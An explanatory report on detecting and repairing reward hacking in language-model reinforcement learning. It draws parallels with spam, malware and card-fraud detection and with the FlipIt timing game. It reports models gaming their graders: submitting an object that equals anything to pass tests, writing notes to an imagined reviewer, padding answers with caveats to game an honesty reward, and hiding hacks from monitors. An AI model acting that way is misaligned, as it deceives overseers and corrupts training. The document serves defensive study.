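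*Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) looks for changes in how training alters the policy's parameters. In a run without hacking, the main direction of the updates changed little between checkpoints 20 and 80, with a similarity of about 0.8. In a run with hacking, the similarity was about 0.2 lower. To use this as an alarm, a developer would need a run without hacking for comparison.

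Reading transcripts is slower but can reveal what a policy is trying to do. In one example from Beigi, Jin and Huang, a model submitted an object that claims to equal anything it is compared with. At step 40, the model treated this as a valid solution in its reasoning. By step 140, it acknowledged that the trick didn't solve the problem but submitted it anyway because it would pass the tests. OpenAI reports that saved training versions of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Tests on unrelated tasks can also help. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tracked a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that learned to hack programming tests, and found that its deception about using tools increased during training, while a comparison model's decreased.

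### Continue or penalise

After correcting the reward, the developer's simplest option is to continue training. This is reasonable if the exploit is still rare, as in the 3% case above. It is riskier once the exploit has become dominant, because correcting the reward may not remove the behavior, as Lu and colleagues and Wolf and colleagues found. When Beigi, Jin and Huang switched from the flawed tests to the complete ones, hacking became rare. But the model could still explain how to exploit the tests, and hacking quickly rebounded when they restored the flawed ones.

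Another option is to penalise the exploit until the policy stops using it. Deng and colleagues and *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT* both raise the risk that this could teach the policy to hide its hacks.

Wu and Tang base their penalty on the policy's internal activity, which may be harder to disguise than its text. They used pairs of everyday sentences, one describing a shortcut and one not, to find a pattern of activity associated with shortcuts. Each attempt's score on this pattern becomes z, the number of standard deviations above the average of its group, and its reward becomes

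r′ = r − 2 × max(z, 0)

In this setup, a program that passes earns 3.5 and one that only compiles earns 0.5. Assume that all hacks in a group have the same high score and all other attempts have the same low one. If one of sixteen attempts is a hack, its score is 3.9 standard deviations above the group mean and its reward falls to −4.2. If twelve are hacks, their scores are only 0.58 standard deviations above the mean and each still earns 2.3, far more than an honest failure. The penalty should therefore be good at stopping a rare exploit from spreading, but much weaker at removing one that is already common.

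### Anthropic's three-day rollback

A rollback avoids having to untrain the exploit. In February 2026, Anthropic was training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning when it noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some training prompts mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun writing these notes on tasks whose prompts did not.

The model had also learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling disclaimers and caveats onto its answers. Anthropic hasn't described how the reward worked, but a grader that gives credit for admitting uncertainty could easily reward caveats that tell the reader nothing. A model trained this way might score higher on honesty while becoming less useful.

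Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a saved version that predated the behaviour. It also changed the environments to stop the model from relearning it. If the saved version did predate the behaviour, then the behaviour emerged and Anthropic noticed it within about three days.

The change to the environments mattered as much as the rollback. At an hour per step, three days is about 72 steps, enough in the growth model for an exploit to grow from 0.1% of attempts to 3.5%. An audit of 200 outputs has only an 18% chance of finding an exploit at 0.1%, so a saved version can pass the audit even though it already uses the exploit occasionally. Resuming training from that version with the same reward would mostly delay the hacking.

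Anthropic hasn't published how common the habits had become or whether they returned later in the run, so it's unclear whether the repair lasted. Anthropic's wider problem with environments continued, and the company froze them in April.

A rollback also discards whatever the policy learned honestly since the saved version, so the developer loses less by noticing the exploit sooner. In the growth model, going back to 0.1% loses about 46 steps if the developer finds the exploit at 1%, and 138 if they find it at 50%. Saving versions frequently limits the loss, because the developer doesn't have to go back further than necessary.

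### Other repairs to the policy

*IR³* is one of two recent methods that try to avoid discarding training. It repairs a finished model by comparing answers from before and after reinforcement learning and inferring a reward that would explain the difference. It then splits this reward into features, looks for those that are unusually strong in a small set of known hacks, and retrains the policy with those features removed or penalized. Beigi, Jin and colleagues report less hacking and a capability loss within 3%, in tests that included overlong answers and excessive refusals. The developer must already have examples of the hack.

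Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, add a penalty during training that keeps the model's usual character, as it appears under a reference prompt, close to what it was before. Reward hacking fell from 42–55% of attempts to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. The penalty prevents a habit from spreading through the model, but it hasn't been shown to remove one that is already there. A developer who discovers an exploit halfway through a run could still roll back to an earlier checkpoint and add the penalty from there.

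## What do spam, fraud and malware detection teach about retraining against an adversary?

Companies have spent decades retraining spam filters, malware scanners and fraud detectors against people who keep finding ways past them. Researchers in these fields have measured how quickly a fixed detector goes out of date, how many new labels it needs to keep working, and how a detector can distort its own retraining data. Developers who update reward sources have similar problems, though the exploits come from a policy they control.

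### Spam: planning for the sender's reply

Ordinary methods for handling changing data account for drift over time, but not for changes made in response to the detector. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) therefore models spam filtering as a game in which the sender alters spam to get it past the filter, and the filter's designer plans for those alterations.

The starting point was a naive Bayes filter, which weights each word by how much more often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail. The filter adds up the weights and blocks a message if the total exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on the penalties for mistakes, which were 1 point for letting a spam message through and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for blocking a legitimate one. With a penalty of 10, the filter blocks a message only if the odds that it is spam exceed 5.5 to 1. With a penalty of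 1,000, the odds must exceed 500 to 1.

The sender gains 20 points for each spam message that gets through and pays for each alteration. The sender's best reply is the cheapest set of alterations that brings the total below the threshold, as long as it costs less than 20. The designer then works backwards. For each incoming message x′, the new filter estimates how often spammers would send it:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam)

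The sum covers every original message x that the sender would turn into x′, including x′ itself if the sender would leave it unchanged. An innocent-looking message scores as suspicious if many spam messages would end up looking like it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list. With a 10-point penalty for each legitimate message blocked, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. After the sender's best reply, it missed all 481. The filter that anticipated this reply missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, whereas the ordinary one had blocked two. Under different rules about what the sender could alter, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the new one missed 164.

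The experiment assumed that each side knew everything relevant about the other, including the filter's weights. Lowd and Meek objected in *Adversarial Learning* that attackers don't have perfect knowledge of a filter.

Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting, and the filter's performance alternated between two values instead of settling. Whatever the sender relied on in one round looked suspicious to the filter in the next. The sender then dropped it and it began to look innocent again, so the displacement was cyclical. Each round's model learned only from that round's mail, so keeping older mail might have broken the cycle.

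### Malware: how fast a detector goes out of date

Researchers have measured the decay of detectors most thoroughly for Android malware. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) collected 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and rebuilt several published detectors. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged apps that are malicious with the share of malicious apps that the detector flags, and has a maximum of 1.

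The better of two malware detectors scored 0.91 when its training and test sets both mixed apps from 2014 to 2016, but only 0.58 when it was trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016. The other detector fell from 0.83 to 0.32. Malware comes in families, so a mixed training set usually contains a relative of each app in the test set, while a detector in real use has to handle families that didn't exist when it was trained.

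Accuracy on held-out comparisons can mislead reward model developers for the same reason if the comparisons come from the same policy versions as the training data. A stricter test would use outputs from a later policy version.

The proportion of malware in the test set also affects a detector's score. One detector, trained on data that was 90% malware, scored 0.96 on a test set with the same proportion and 0.30 on one with a realistic 10%. Similarly, the proportion of attempts that are reward hacks affects how many of a monitor's flags are correct. For the commands-only monitor in *Terminal Wrench*, 90% of flags are correct if half of all attempts are hacks, but only 8% are correct if 1% of attempts are hacks.

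In an extended version of *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) followed detectors for four years after training. The table shows the average score of one detector, trained on apps from 2014 and never updated.

| Months after training | Score |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | 0.75 |
| 7–9 | 0.74 |
| 10–12 | 0.62 |
| 22–24 | 0.41 |
| 43–45 | 0.55 |
| 46–48 | 0.14 |

The detector performed steadily for nine months and then declined unevenly, so a few good months didn't prove that it was still up to date. Retraining it every month on all new apps, correctly labelled, raised its four-year average from 0.50 to 0.79. Kan and colleagues didn't compare monthly retraining with longer intervals, so the results don't show how rarely a developer could retrain.

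How often to retrain also depends on the field. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* (Chen, Ding and Wagner, 2023), the F1 score of a detector trained on a year of apps fell from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months. Detectors for Windows programs and PDF files drifted much less in tests by Kan and colleagues, though the PDF test lasted only ten weeks.

### How many new labels are enough?

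Labelling every new app is unrealistic. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day by hand. They compared labelling every app with active learning, in which people label only the examples expected to improve the detector most, in this case the apps whose classification was most uncertain. The table shows the results for their better detector over two years of monthly retraining.

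| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | Working days at 80 a day | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.577 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.708 |
| 5% | 3,589 | 45 | 0.782 |
| 25% | 17,989 | 225 | 0.821 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.818 |

Labelling 1% of the apps gave more than half the benefit of labelling everything, and labelling 5% gave 85%. Over the four years that Kan and colleagues studied, labelling 1% gave slightly less than half. A small, steady supply of well-chosen labels therefore provides much of the benefit of labelling everything, which is encouraging for developers who rely on slow expert raters.

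Sending raters only the pairs that a reward model is uncertain about could miss exploits, however. The model may confidently rank an exploit above an honest answer, and raters would then probably never see that pair. Adv-RM's search for answers on which two reward models disagree is better suited to finding confident mistakes.

Later work on malware tries to learn more from each label. Chen and colleagues judge uncertainty partly by how similar an app is to others, and report steadier performance over seven years than earlier methods. *CITADEL* (2025) also learns from unlabelled apps by randomly changing some of their features during training. It cites nearly 300,000 new malicious Android apps a month. At 80 a day, one company would need about ten years to label a single month's apps.

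Labels can also arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues took their labels from antivirus programs, whose verdicts take about a year to settle, but their retraining experiments assumed that correct labels were available every month. *ActDroid* (2024) found that tests without labelling delays can be misleading about which design choices work well. Active learning made up for the lost accuracy while using up to 76% less labelled data.

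### Card fraud: a detector that shapes its own labels

Fraud investigators get a few labels quickly and the rest much later. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe the process at a payment company they worked with. A model scores each authorised transaction, and investigators phone the cardholders behind the riskiest ones. Those transactions, and others on the same cards, get labels almost immediately. For the rest, the company waits for customers to dispute a charge, and after perhaps a month it counts every undisputed transaction as genuine. The company retrains the model daily on whatever labels it has.

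Using a fraud model to choose which cards to check biases the retraining data in two ways. The fresh labels cover only cards that the old model flagged, so they contain little information about new kinds of fraud that it misses. Fraud that neither the model nor the customer detects enters the data as genuine, which trains the next model to ignore it.

The same thing can happen when a developer retrains a judge on confirmed hacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are hacks and the developer uses the *Terminal Wrench* monitor to choose which outputs people check. At its measured error rates, the monitor flags 44 hacks and 45 honest outputs, and people label those correctly. If the developer treats the other 911 as honest, the new training data contains 56 hacks labelled as good work. The monitor misses these kinds of hack, so the policy has an incentive to use them more.

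Checking some unflagged outputs at random would limit the damage. A random 50 of the 911 would contain about three hacks on average, with a 96% chance of at least one. A fraud company could do this too, but each check means phoning a customer, probably about a genuine purchase. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) proposes a framework for deciding when fraud teams can automate, based on fresh audit evidence and reviewers' workload.

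Dal Pozzolo and colleagues train one model on recent investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combine their scores:

score = w · (recent model) + (1 − w) · (delayed model)

The weight w, between 0 and 1, controls how much the recent model counts. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) compared this method with training on all the labels together. Keeping the labels separate gave substantially more precise alerts, which they attribute to a faster reaction to changes in fraud. In a pooled dataset, the many old transactions would outweigh the few new ones, much as old preference labels dilute the effect of a new guideline. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) keeps the two models and also selects some transactions to investigate because their labels would be useful for training.

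A developer could try the same split with a reward model, though pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues, whose labelling standards never changed.

Fraud teams can also respond to a newly discovered fraud before they have the labels to retrain their model. Investigators can immediately write a rule that blocks it, and remove the rule if it causes too many false alarms. This is similar to adding a line to a judge's prompt while collecting examples to fine-tune the judge.

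### FlipIt: when should a defender move?

van Dijk, Juels and colleagues (2013), in *FlipIt*, studied the timing of repairs when the defender can't see attacks happening. An attacker and a defender compete for a resource, such as a password. Either can take control at any time by paying a cost, but players find out who was in control only when they move. A player's benefit is the share of time in control minus the average cost of moving. For a reward source, a new exploit takes control away from the developer, and a refresh takes it back.

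Suppose a new exploit appears every T days and the developer refreshes the reward source every D days, where D is shorter than T. The developer doesn't know when the exploits will appear. The chance that one appears between two refreshes is D/T, and it then lasts for half the interval on average. If each refresh costs as much as losing c days of clean training, the developer's benefit is

1 − D/(2T) − c/D

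This is largest when D = √(2cT). If an exploit appears every ten days and a refresh takes one day, the developer should refresh about every 4.5 days, and the reward source would be exploitable 22% of the time. If a refresh takes a quarter of a day, both figures halve, to about 2.2 days and 11%. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends this periodic game to attackers with insider help.

Van Dijk and colleagues prove that, against an opponent who gets no information during the game, regular moves with a random starting time beat other schedules with independent random gaps and the same average rate. Regular moves work badly against an attacker who learns when the defender last moved, because the attacker can take over immediately after each one. Random gaps remove that advantage. A policy doesn't normally see the developer's audit schedule, so regular audits should be fine in training. They would be riskier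 if the policy could tell when people were checking its work.

Alarms are a form of feedback, and van Dijk and colleagues found that any feedback about the opponent helps. But they analysed only defenders who move without feedback, and conjectured that an adaptive defender would do better against an attacker who learns the time of the last move. *When to Reset Your Keys* (2016) called adaptive defence with partial feedback an open problem and proposed learning the timing from experience. *QFlip* (2019) used reinforcement learning to adapt the timing, partly because an earlier adaptive strategy wasn't always optimal.

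The game is a much simplified model of training. Each move transfers control completely, whereas an exploit in the growth model spreads gradually. In training, a refresh doesn't restore control if the policy has already learned the exploit, though a rollback might.

### An opponent the developer controls

Fraudsters keep adapting while a fraud team waits for labels, but a developer can pause training so that the policy doesn't change in the meantime. The pause can last until the reward model is repaired, even if that takes longer than the policy run itself, though it leaves computers idle and delays the release.

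The developer can also sample as many outputs from the policy as needed. Dalvi and colleagues had to calculate the sender's best reply from assumptions about the sender's costs, but a developer can train a copy of the policy against the current reward source for another 50 steps and see what it does. Raters can then label the copy's exploits before the main run finds them. This won't catch every exploit, because runs with identical settings can differ and the copy may find different exploits from the main run.

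A detector can also hold back cases it is unsure about. When Pendlebury and colleagues tried this, their better detector's score rose from 0.577 to 0.717 without any new labels, but it also quarantined 10,283 apps for someone to inspect. In training, the developer can drop uncertain attempts from the update, because no customer is waiting for a decision. This might also discard unusual answers that are especially good.

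In other respects a policy is a harder opponent than a spammer. Spammers usually have to guess how a filter works, but a policy trains directly on the detector's score. At 256 attempts per step, it receives scores for 25,600 attempts in 100 steps. The assumption that Lowd and Meek found unrealistic for spam is closer to the truth for a policy, although the policy sees only the reward source's scores, not its inner workings.

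A policy may also face fewer constraints than a spammer. A spam message still has to sell something, so the sender gives up when altering it is no longer profitable. An exploit only has to earn reward. The drift penalty reduces that reward, but the penalty can be small compared with the reward for passing a test.

The time scale is also shorter in policy training. The Android detector lasted nine months before declining, while the frozen reward model in the Cooper experiment failed near step 120. A developer who doesn't pause training has far less time to collect labels than a security company does.

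False alarms do a different kind of harm in training than in spam filtering. Dalvi and colleagues assume that people who send legitimate mail don't change it in response to the filter, so the only harm from a wrongly blocked message is that it is lost. In training, honest and dishonest outputs come from the same policy, and withholding reward from honest work teaches the policy to do less of it. Lu and colleagues found that their policy solved fewer new tasks when they used a detector to cancel rewards than when they repaired the tests.
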